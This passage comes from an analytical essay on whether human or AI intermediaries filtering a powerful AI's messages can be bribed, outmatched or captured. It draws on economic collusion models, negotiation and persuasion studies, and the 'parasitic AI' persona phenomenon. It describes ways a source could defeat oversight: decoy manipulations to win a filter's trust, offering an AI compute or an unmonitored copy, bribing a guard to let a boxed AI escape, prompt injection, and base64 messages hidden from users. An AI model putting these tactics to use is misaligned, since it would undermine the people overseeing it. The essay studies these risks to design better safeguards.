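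If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, she can give the engineer a fixed salary. He gains nothing by lying, so he may as well tell the truth. But if the worker can reward him secretly, a fixed salary makes him easy to bribe, because he earns the same salary whether or not he lies. For the same reason, a fixed fee from a central fund would presumably have been a weak reform without the back-checks.

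To keep the engineer honest, the owner has to make the truth worth more to him than the largest bribe the worker would pay. Economists call an arrangement that achieves this *collusion-proof*. For an intermediary that has found something wrong with a source's message, the condition is roughly

reward for a truthful warning ≥ (value of silence to the source × share that reaches the intermediary) − (chance of being caught × penalty)

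The reward here is whatever the intermediary earns by warning people, beyond what it would earn by keeping quiet.

Suppose a source wants a city council to adopt a plan with a hidden flaw, and the intermediary finds the flaw. The source would pay up to 100 for silence, but secret payments are awkward, so each unit it pays is worth only 0.6 to the intermediary. The largest bribe is therefore worth 60 to the intermediary, and the reward for a truthful warning must be at least 60. If keeping quiet also carries a 25% chance of a penalty of 200, the intermediary loses 50 on average by staying silent, and the reward can fall to 10.

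These rewards needn't cost the council much. Suppose one message in twenty deserves a warning, and the intermediary would do the job for an average of 20 per message. A reward of 60 then costs an average of 3 per message, so the council can lower the basic fee to 17 and still spend an average of 20.

Now suppose silence is worth 10,000 to the source. Without a penalty, the reward has to be 6,000, which averages 300 per message. To keep its spending at 20, the council would have to charge the intermediary 280 per message, which few could afford. If the council charges nothing and pays no basic fee, it spends 300 per message, fifteen times what an incorruptible intermediary would cost. An intermediary that dislikes risk would want even more, since it would earn nothing from nineteen messages in twenty.

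The same penalty now lowers the reward only from 6,000 to 5,950. Without a reward, the council would need a penalty of 24,000, which may be more than the intermediary has to lose.

The council could instead make silence less valuable. If the intermediary's report alone decides whether the plan goes ahead, the source has a great deal to gain by buying it. If the council begins with one street and waits a year before extending the plan, one false report gains the source much less. But the council then has to wait longer for any benefits, including those of good plans. (It could also divide the work between several intermediaries, as "Whether several intermediaries fail independently" discusses.)

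Tirole's example of the engineer shows a further problem with paying for warnings. If the owner pays the engineer for each faulty piece he reports, the worker can make more faulty pieces and the two can split the reward. If she pays him more for reporting fewer faults, he can hide them. Tirole concludes that the owner, who in this example sees only that the pieces have arrived, does better without the engineer.

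A superhuman source could do something similar by sending crude manipulative messages as decoys, so that the intermediary could catch them and collect the rewards. This would take the source almost no effort, and each catch would make the council more confident in the intermediary.

### Evidence that an intermediary can hide but not forge

The reward of 60 works best if the intermediary has to show evidence it couldn't have invented, so that the council pays only for warnings somebody can verify. For example, the intermediary could hide a signed letter in which the source promises a councillor a house, but it couldn't forge one to claim the reward.

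Often the intermediary can offer only its opinion. It might report that the third chapter of the plan is subtly misleading when nobody on the council can follow that chapter. If the council pays 60 for every such warning, the intermediary can issue one for every message. The watchdogs in Christiano's story also frightened people with warnings that nobody could check.

The council must therefore make false warnings unprofitable as well. If it has a 25% chance of exposing a false warning, the penalty has to exceed 240 to outweigh a reward of 60. If it can never tell a false warning from a true one, any reward large enough to compete with the bribe also makes false warnings profitable, so the council has to depend on the intermediary's honesty.

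Unverifiable reports also allow extortion. An innocent source that would lose 100 from a false warning might pay the intermediary to withhold it. If the council offers a reward for warnings, the threat of a false warning is more believable, because the intermediary profits from issuing one. An innocent source then has the same reason to bribe the intermediary as a guilty one.

In Gujarat, an auditor could report any pollution reading. The regulator could have the reading checked only because a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. There may be no comparable way to check an argument that only a superhuman mind fully understands.

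Duflo and colleagues discuss another kind of check, which the economist Rahman proposed in 2012. For example, a shop owner occasionally adds $20 to the cash register and sees whether the cashier reports the surplus. For pollution audits, the regulator would have to ask randomly chosen factories to pollute more, which Duflo and colleagues thought might be impractical. People could test a message filter much more easily, by adding manipulative messages to those from the source. This would catch a lazy filter. But the test messages would be only as subtle as people could make them, and a corrupt filter that could tell them apart from the source's messages would flag the tests and let the rest through.

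### Bribing the checker, or paying nobody to look

Checking rarely and punishing harshly saves money but may fail in practice because checkers can be bribed, which is one reason Duflo and colleagues preferred moderate penalties and fairly frequent checks. A 1% chance of a penalty of 5,000 costs a dishonest intermediary 50 on average, the same as a 25% chance of a penalty of 200. But with rarer checks there are fewer checkers to bribe, and the intermediary would pay each one up to 5,000 to stay quiet, compared with up to 200 under the smaller penalty.

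The checkers are intermediaries too, so adding another layer of them may only move the problem. Tirole observes that special police forces that investigate the police don't solve everything.

The source might also pay the intermediary before the intermediary finds anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to the case where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore this kind of deal when monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information.

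A simplified calculation suggests why the cost of looking matters. Suppose examining a message properly costs the intermediary 2, and one message in twenty warrants a warning that earns a reward. The source gains an average of 5 per message if the intermediary doesn't look, so it could pay up to 5, which is worth 3 to the intermediary. For honest work to pay better, the average reward per message has to cover both the cost of examination and the value of the bribe, a total of 5, so each warning has to earn 100. If examination costs only 0.1, a reward of 62 is enough, which is close to the original 60.

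Bribing an auditor to skip a measurement leaves less evidence than bribing one to falsify it. An auditor who measures dirty smoke and reports a clean figure must hide the true reading, which a colleague might reveal, but if nobody takes the measurement, there is no reading to hide. The low audit fees in Gujarat suggest that plants often paid auditors not to measure.

### Favours and promises

Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take some form other than money, because money is easier to notice and to use as evidence. Workers can reward a lenient foreman by neither complaining about him nor going on strike. A doctoral student may do research for the adviser who recommends them. A defence contractor can later employ the civil servant who supervised it. Even if everybody knows about the job, they may be unable to prove it was a reward, since the contractor can say it hired him for his talent.

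Nobody can enforce a promise of this kind in court. Tirole argues that repetition is the main thing that enforces it. If the contractor never hires the officials who helped it, later officials will stop helping.

This gives a rough test of whether a source's promise is credible. If silence is worth 100 to the source each time, the source pays only afterwards, and the intermediary never helps it again after a broken promise, then the source gains by keeping its word only if the payment is at most 100 × *d*, where *d* is the chance that the relationship continues after each deal. To beat an honest reward of 30, the source has to pay 50, because each unit it pays counts as only 0.6. The promise is therefore credible only if the relationship has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each deal.

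Tirole therefore sees an advantage in short relationships. His examples are outside consultants, mobile civil servants and anonymous journal reviewers, who usually deal with an author only once. A newcomer knows less, though, and short relationships don't always prevent collusion. Gujarat already limited an audit firm to three years with the same plant, but an auditor with a reputation for strictness could presumably lose business from other plants as well. Similarly, a source that deals with thousands of intermediaries has a reason to keep its promises to each if they can learn how it treated the others.

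Tirole points out that the agent usually knows what the supervisor saw, so the agent can tell whether the supervisor kept the bargain between them. The principal, here the people served, finds it much harder to tell whether the supervisor is loyal. A superhuman source would know which flaw it had hidden in the council's plan, and would see at once whether the warning had appeared.

The largest bribes may be the least credible. If a single act of silence would give the source permanent control of the city, the source wouldn't need the intermediary again, so the prospect of future deals would give it no reason to pay. A sensible intermediary would demand payment in advance. But an intermediary might believe the promise without good reason, and a very persuasive source could make this more likely.

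### What could bribe an AI intermediary

Gujarat's auditors needed clients and income, but an AI intermediary might need neither. If it aims only to assess the message it is given, it has no use for money or future favours, so the source has nothing to bribe it with. This is an advantage over a human intermediary if developers can build such a system and confirm that they have.

However, developers usually train AI systems towards some measure of success, and the source may be able to influence that measure. Suppose a company keeps adjusting its filter to raise user satisfaction. The source could be charming and useful whenever the filter lets its messages through, and slow or unhelpful after each warning. Users would blame the filter, and the company would adjust it to give fewer warnings. This resembles the foreman whose shop runs smoothly as long as he takes the workers' side, though the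 filter need not understand that anyone is rewarding it.

An AI that pursued longer-term goals could be open to something closer to an ordinary bribe. If it acted to gain computing power or to avoid modification, a source could offer it processor time, or somewhere to run a copy of itself outside its controller's reach. Secret payments between machines might also lose less value than those between people. If the intermediary got the full value of each unit paid, the reward needed in the council example would rise from 60 to 100.

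It is less clear what the council could offer an AI in return, since a bonus that would motivate a person may be of no use to it. A developer can reward a system during training to change how it behaves later, but that isn't the same as giving it a bonus for a particular warning. If the system has no lasting interests, the threat of a penalty won't deter it either. Its honesty would have to come from training, and back-checks would help mainly by showing the developers what to correct.

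The source could also pay whoever controls the AI instead of trying to influence the AI itself. Gujarat's reform is most useful for this case, because it shows that separating checkers from the parties they inspect can work even without finding more honest checkers. A company that runs a powerful AI and also supplies the filter for its messages is in much the same position as a factory that hires its own auditor. A public body could instead choose the filters and pay for them from a common fund.

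The company could still pay. Duflo and colleagues recommended charging the plants to maintain the central fund, as long as the plants no longer chose the auditor or negotiated the fee. But random assignment does little if every available filter is a copy of the same model.

Another defence Tirole describes is to give the supervisor less to decide. He thinks the threat of collusion helps explain why organisations become bureaucracies, in which a foreman may have no power to excuse a worker's absence even when he knows the reason for it. A filter that blocks every message containing a request for money has little discretion, so there is little to gain by bribing it. But it would also block a hospital's honest appeal for funds, and would miss a manipulative argument that contained no such request.

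### The guard with a dying daughter

A human intermediary has needs that only a superhuman source might be able to meet. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, imagine that astronomers receive an alien message containing an artificial intelligence. A small group of officials runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it.

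The AI first offers a cure for cancer in exchange for 10% more computing capacity. Accepting seems rational, but the officials then begin a trade with "no clear limit". Then one night, the AI tells a guard that his daughter is dying of cancer and that he can have the cure in return for something small.

In the earlier examples, a secret payment lost value on its way to the intermediary, but the cure gains value. It may take almost no resources for the AI to provide, and the guard may value it more than anything he owns. Suppose the AI would give up at most 100 units to get his help, and each unit it spends on the cure is worth 100 units to him. His employers would then have to offer him a reward of 10,000 for refusing. They might have that much money, but he might not accept any amount in place of the cure, which they don't have.

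The promise is also easier to believe than most, because the AI can hand over the cure first, or enough of it for the girl to start recovering. It can then withhold the rest of the treatment until the guard does what it asks.

His employers could reduce the temptation by obtaining the cure openly and giving it to every patient, including his daughter, so that the AI could no longer bribe him with it. Somebody would have to decide whether the treatment is safe, and Hippke and Learned ask whether people should build it if it consists of tiny robots that nobody understands. The AI could also still find something else that he or his colleagues want. Employers could choose guards with no sick relatives, but those relatives may fall ill later. A guard who refuses every gift may still come to sympathise with the prisoner, a kind of capture discussed in "Bank supervisors who come to identify with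 banks".

Hippke and Learned go further and argue that if the chance of escape is above zero in every period, the AI will eventually get out. With a constant 1% chance each year, the chance of escape within a century is about 63%. But escape isn't certain if the guards improve quickly enough. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance stays below 2% forever. Hippke and Learned don't measure how often guards accept such offers, so their story shows how a bribe could work but not how likely it is.

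They don't recommend destroying the message either, except for people who want to avoid all risk. They strongly encourage people to read it because they consider the danger very small and the possible benefits very large. This judgement depends partly on the sender probably being friendly, so it doesn't help the guard if the sender is unfriendly.

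## Agents outmatched by stronger agents in Anthropic's Project Deal

An intermediary that nobody has bribed can still serve people badly if the other side has a stronger one. This happened in *Project Deal* (2026), a small experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI agents bought and sold belongings for Anthropic's employees, and in some of the markets the company gave some employees a weaker agent without telling them.

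### Four markets in one office

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office volunteered for Project Deal. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each employee's answers into instructions for an agent and gave the agent $100 to spend. Each employee later received a gift card for $100, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

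For a week, the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, the office's messaging system. Employees couldn't step in during a negotiation or approve a deal before it became final.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everybody. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The same person could have Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions, so differences in the results are fairly good evidence of differences between the models.

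Only one market led to real exchanges, and employees didn't learn which until they had completed a survey. In that market, all the agents were Opus, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The deals in the mixed markets were made on Slack but never carried out, so nobody lost money because of a Haiku agent.

### What the weaker agent cost

In the mixed markets, Opus users completed 2.07 more deals on average than Haiku users. To compare prices, Anthropic used the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The mean price was $20.05, so each difference was about an eighth of that.

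Some individual differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike for the same owner to the same buyer for $38. For a lab-grown ruby, the Opus agent asked for $60 and several interested agents bid the price up to $65, while the Haiku agent asked for $40 and came down to $35.

The agents chose their own trading partners, which makes the price differences harder to interpret. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 difference came from searching well rather than bargaining well. Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average, compared with $18.63 in deals between two Opus agents, but this gap may partly reflect differences in the items sold. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

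### What the users noticed

After the trading, employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Employees also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run. Anthropic concluded that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

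The rankings support this only weakly, because 28 people are too few to reveal a modest preference. Seventeen of them (61%) preferred their Opus run, but a statistically significant result required 20. Even if 61% of all users preferred their Opus run, a group of 28 would include 20 who did only about one time in six. Some users may well have sensed a difference, but they couldn't have relied on the feeling, because guessing that Opus had represented them in the run they preferred would have been right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

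These employees also knew more than ordinary customers would, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets before they ranked them. A customer with one agent in one market would see that the bike had sold for $38, but not that it had sold for $65 in another.

Even a seller who could see the prices both models got might need many sales to notice that one did better. In the mixed markets, 44 items sold once through Haiku and once through Opus. Opus got $3.64 more on average, but Anthropic's figures imply that the standard deviation of the difference across items was about $9. A seller would need to compare about 24 items to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and the average employee in the real market sold fewer than three.

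Users can easily notice some other mistakes. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he could see by looking at it. Recognising an underpriced sale would have required knowing what a better agent could have got. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent bargains. Of the employees who answered, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

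### Why telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference

Some employees wanted their agents to be friendly to colleagues, while others told them to start with low offers and negotiate hard. The aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more. But those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, perhaps because they owned more valuable things. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

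The agents could generally follow instructions. When one employee asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it tipped its hat and wiped away tears while haggling over a bike. But an instruction to be tough may change an agent's manner without improving its judgement of how low a seller will go or when to look for another seller.

However, the experiment doesn't show that such instructions are useless. Anthropic estimated that aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more per item, with a margin of error of roughly $4 either way. The true effect could therefore be a saving of about $3, more than buyers saved by having Opus as their agent.

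Other instructions can matter a great deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models over supply contracts, and told each agent how quickly a deal would lose value for each side with every round of delay. When GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini bargained with each other or with copies of themselves, buyers got about 67% of the gains from trade if the deal lost value slowly for them and quickly for the seller. When these rates were reversed, buyers got about 26%. Unlike an instruction to bargain hard, such an instruction changes what the agent is trying to maximise. In this experiment, both sides also knew how delay affected the other.

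### Bigger gaps and other companies' models

Project Deal was a pilot. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered, and the median price of the items they traded was $12. Nobody had much reason to trick another person's agent, and all the agents were Claude models. Simulations lack real owners and goods, but they cover more models and larger differences in skill.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models from three developers negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 50 products and with five buyer budgets. Only the seller knew the wholesale price. The researchers looked at the 39 scenarios that ended in a deal in every pairing being compared. Relative to having the strong model DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, replacing the buyer with a weaker model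 raised the average price by about 1% to 2%, and replacing the seller with a weaker model lowered it by about 7% to 14%. Because profit is only part of the price, the sellers would have lost a larger share of their profit.

Liang and Xu also found that having a weaker model hurt sellers more than buyers. The table shows the effect of replacing a stronger model with a weaker one on one side of the deal.

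| Experiment | Weaker model as seller | Weaker model as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Project Deal, Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5 | $2.68 less per item, about 13% of the mean price | $2.45 more per item, about 12% |
| Zhu and colleagues, three weaker models instead of DeepSeek-R1 | Price 7% to 14% lower | Price 1% to 2% higher |
| Liang and Xu, GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 | Keeps 48% of the gains from trade instead of 62% | Gets 35% of the gains instead of 38% |

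Across companies, the more capable model didn't always do better. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship model at the time, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% in the same role. Liang and Xu could identify these bargaining habits but not their causes. A general measure of capability may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will represent somebody.

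Some weak agents made mistakes that a simple check would have caught. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Liang and Xu found that the least capable models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the most capable. They recommend that firms using weak models automatically check each contract's profit.

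A check that stops only loss-making contracts would miss subtler losses, where an agent still makes a profit but a smaller one. GPT-5-mini made an average profit of $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 made $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini.

Weak agents can also give away information that their users need kept private. Zhu and colleagues told buyer agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them when the seller asked. Sellers then moved their prices towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. An intermediary that answers a source's questions could reveal which arguments its users find hard to resist.

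A user who sees only how many deals an agent closes, and how fast, might prefer an agent that bargains poorly. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the model Doubao 2.0 Pro closed its deals as a seller in an average of 2.14 rounds but scored only 0.55 on the benchmark's measure of surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.39 rounds and scored at least 0.75.

### Whether stronger models can talk weaker ones round

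An intermediary that filters messages needs to resist misleading arguments, which is a somewhat different skill from getting a good price. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the first skill in a simulated market. AI assistants chose restaurants and contractors for customers, while some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about competitors in their descriptions. Others inserted text that looked like a system instruction to choose them, an attack called prompt injection.

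Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the manipulative business. All the models, including Sonnet 4.5, strongly favoured the first offer they received, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time. A business could therefore win these customers without deceiving them, by answering faster than its competitors.

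In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model can persuade another to change its answer. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. When a reasoning model showed its steps to another model, its success rate at persuasion rose by 21 percentage points on average. Reasoning also made models up to 10 points less likely to accept a wrong answer on factual questions, though the persuader seems to have gained more from it.

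Meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion sometimes persuaded other models as well as a coherent argument did, so a source wouldn't need superhuman insight to persuade them.

A model that is good at persuading others may still be easy to persuade. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the most persuasive models, including Mistral and Phi-3, were also among the easiest to persuade. DeepSeek-R1 was very hard to persuade but only average at persuading others. A developer who chose the most persuasive model as a filter could therefore end up with one that is easily persuaded.

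Resistance to persuasion in one task is also a poor guide to competence in another. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) compared six models in three subject areas and found that GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to persuade. Yet in Liang and Xu's experiment, the same model agreed to loss-making contracts in 36% of negotiations, the highest rate among the nine models.

In the same belief study, training on examples of persuasion attempts made some models more resistant. Mistral-7B's resistance rose from 36% to 79% and GPT-4o-mini's rose to 99%, but Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures. The gains are encouraging for familiar tactics but don't show how the trained models would respond to a more capable persuader using new ones.

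How easily a model is persuaded also depends on the subject. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), the two most easily persuaded models changed their decision in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, but persuasion was largely ineffective when the right choice was clear. This fits Dai's concern about conversations where nobody has an agreed test for a sound argument.

Some apparent persuasion may just be instability in a model's opinions. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) checked whether models kept a new opinion through eight unrelated exchanges. A Llama model showed the most lasting changes when nobody had used a persuasion tactic on it. Without such a comparison, researchers could easily credit the persuader with a change that would have happened anyway.

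None of these experiments settles Christiano's parity claim, because they measured whether a model gave in, not whether it could recognise manipulation. The capability gaps were also far smaller than the one between a superhuman source and any filter people could build today.

### Outmatched or captured

The Haiku agents were outmatched and got worse terms, but nothing in Anthropic's results suggests that they were captured. They worked from their users' instructions, and nobody paid them to favour the other side.

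The two problems need different remedies. Gujarat's auditors became more honest when factories could no longer choose or pay them, but changing who paid Haiku would not have got a higher price for the bike. A Haiku user needed a more capable agent or a weaker opponent. But replacing a captured model with a more capable one could increase the damage if the same party could capture the replacement.

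An intermediary's results may not show which problem it has. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the copy acting as buyer got 91% of the gains from trade. The copies were equally capable, and nobody had bribed the seller. The seller may have learned to put buyers first, or it may just be bad at selling, but an owner who saw only the contracts would have good reason to suspect a bribe.

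One possible test is to have the agent negotiate with a weaker opponent. If its results improve, it was probably outmatched before. But a bribed agent's results would also improve if the new opponent hadn't bribed it, so someone would also have to check that the original opponent had no way to pay it.

Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage because it had a stronger agent to sell the same items. If Opus agents had worked only for the other side, Haiku users would have had no better prices to compare theirs with. People dealing with a superhuman source would be in this position. They could compare several filters and keep the best, but without a filter as capable as the source, they couldn't measure how much the best one missed.

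A manipulation that an intermediary misses is also harder to measure than a bad price. The bike's owner could in principle compare $38 with $65, but a city council that adopts a misleading plan has no such figures to compare and may go on thinking its intermediary did well.

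## People who came to speak for a chatbot

A human go-between can come to take a source's side, even if nobody pays them. This risk remains even though an attacker can't copy a person and practise on the copy, as they could with an AI. In 2025, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, began posting its messages from their own accounts and campaigning on its behalf after coming to believe in its cause. These users betrayed no duty, because nobody had appointed them to protect anyone.

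### The persona and its followers

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes how users typically came to speak for a chatbot. In April 2025, a user would report having "awakened" a being inside ChatGPT. Lopez calls such a being a persona, the character a chatbot takes on in a conversation. Some users had pasted in a "seed", a short prompt that someone else had designed to bring out such a persona. About a month later, the user would introduce the persona on Reddit with a few words of their own and a long manifesto by the chatbot. The chatbot then wrote more and more of the account's posts, and by July some accounts posted almost nothing written by a human.

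Many of these pairs tested and spread new seeds, saved descriptions of the persona so that it could continue on another company's model, founded forums, or campaigned for AI rights. Many of the manifestos were openly meant to end up in the training data of later models. In one case, two personas conversing through their users' accounts switched to base64, an encoding that people can't read at sight. Lopez decoded the messages and found commitments to non-violence. The users presumably didn't know what the messages said and would have passed on a threat just as readily.

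Most cases began with GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that OpenAI retired on 7 August 2025. Many people in these communities grieved as though a friend or lover had died. A campaign to bring the model back succeeded within days, though many users suspected that the restored version was weaker.

The campaign matters for any plan that relies on a controller being able to replace a bad intermediary. OpenAI owned the model and could switch it off at will, yet reversed its decision within a week. Some campaigners may have believed they were saving a person, while others probably just liked how GPT-4o wrote. OpenAI would have had trouble telling the two groups apart, and both were customers.

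### What the collected cases can and can't support

Lopez read hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and avoided AI tools in case they distorted the research. Reading public posts can reveal that something is happening, but it is a poor way to measure how often, because it misses people who don't post, such as users who became quieter because of a persona or who grew attached to one and told nobody. Even 1,000 cases would be only about one in 190,000 of the daily users that Lopez assumes ChatGPT had, but the real number of cases could be far higher.

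The search also had no comparison group. Lopez lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. People with these traits may be more susceptible, or they may just be more willing to write about such experiences on Reddit. Lopez also met grandmothers, teenagers, successful developers and former sceptics among the followers.

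There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. Perhaps the chatbot flattered people, as systems tend to do when developers train them on user approval. Lopez found that most personas promoted mystical ideas but some rejected them, apparently because their users did, which suggests that the chatbot was reflecting its users. But the number of cases jumped at the start of April, and the version of GPT-4o that became notorious for flattery didn't come out until late that month. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the jump.

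Another possibility is that these users were already unwell. A commenter who had known people with schizophrenia recognised the pattern of believing oneself indispensable to a huge mission, and thought the chatbot had reinforced existing beliefs. This could explain who became a follower, but not why so many cases appeared within a few weeks, since the population can't have changed that quickly.

Role-play may explain much of the writing. A commenter who had collected similar passages from older models argued that the passages draw on stock themes from internet fiction. If so, a user who pastes in a mystical prompt would get a mystical character. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half worked. Role-play explains the manifestos better than people's devotion to the characters.

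Another commenter thought many followers were acting reasonably on a mistaken belief, because someone who believed a suffering, conscious being needed help would naturally post its appeals. Lopez replied that followers also enjoyed an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI encouraged, and that good motives don't make the relationship harmless.

These explanations require different precautions. A developer can train a model to flatter less, and an employer can try to screen out vulnerable people. Neither step would stop a healthy, thoughtful go-between from concluding that the source is a moral patient (a being whose welfare matters in itself) and deserves an advocate. She might be right about a future digital mind, but her employers would still have lost a neutral go-between.

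### OpenAI's rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The newsletter Platformer calculated that these rates amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

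These are counts of conversations that OpenAI's system flagged, and the company warns that some false positives are unavoidable when the condition is so rare. For illustration, if the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would flag about 400,000 healthy people every week, which is most of the 560,000. The system could also miss people, which would push the true figure up.

The rates don't show that ChatGPT caused anything, because people develop psychosis without it too, and OpenAI gave no rate for similar people who don't use chatbots. They also don't measure the number of persona followers, because somebody can be very attached to a chatbot without campaigning for it, and a calm believer in AI rights might not appear in either figure.

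OpenAI did find that the choice of model matters. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI's later post, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), reported more than 900 million weekly users and said that a court had combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California. The post gave no new rates. Applied to 900 million users, the two old rates would give about 630,000 and 1.35 million people, but OpenAI had changed its models by then and had warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

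### AI against expert persuaders

Controlled experiments can show what a conversation does to people who didn't seek out a persona. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, the targets rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or AI persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

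| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
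| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. No individual did better than the AI once the researchers allowed for chance.

The AI's lead seems to have come mostly from volume. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were true. The targets' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

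In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the same policies again, usually ten months after they chatted. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effects on donations were also undetectable after about four and a half months.

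So one conversation influences ordinary people a little, and mostly for a while. That makes it more believable that a chatbot could influence its followers, but running a forum for a persona is a much bigger change than 1.9 points. The followers talked to their chatbots for weeks or months, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up matters a great deal for a go-between. Suppose she has one such conversation a month for a year, always on the same question. If each one only restores the effect of the first, her opinion stays about 11 to 13 points from where it began. If each one adds another 12.9 points, which then shrink by the same proportion every month to 1.9 after ten months, she ends the year about 67 points away. The second figure is surely too high, since she would hear the same arguments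 again and have less room left to move. But the data don't show where between these figures the real change would fall.

### Whether expertise would protect a go-between

The debaters and canvassers in these experiments were doing the persuading, so their results don't show how well they would resist persuasion. Being good at persuading may not make someone good at resisting it, as the earlier comparison of AI models suggested.

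The closest evidence compares people by how much they already knew about the issue. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowledge may therefore help somewhat, although these figures measure only the AI's lead, not how far it moved well-informed people in total. A specialist reading messages from a superhuman source would also often understand the subject less well than the source does.

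Knowing about the danger may not protect people either. One commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* had heard of these personas and set out to study them. The commenter reports spending April to late June in a trance-like state with grandiose delusions, while short of sleep because of work. This is one person's unverified account.

Limits on length and speed look more promising, because they don't depend on the reader's judgement. In the experiment with the coached debaters, they removed about 30% of the AI's effect. The other 70% remained, and it was as large as the effect of the best human persuaders in the study. (Professionals can also change slowly without hearing any particular argument, as "Bank supervisors who come to identify with banks" describes.)

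### Trust from good advice

A source may not need to argue well if people already have excellent reasons to believe it. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Cody Rushing makes this case for AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. Rushing imagines such an AI whose goal is to make a politician falsely believe that a longtime adviser is undermining her. She once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and she has listened to it since her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs as a result.

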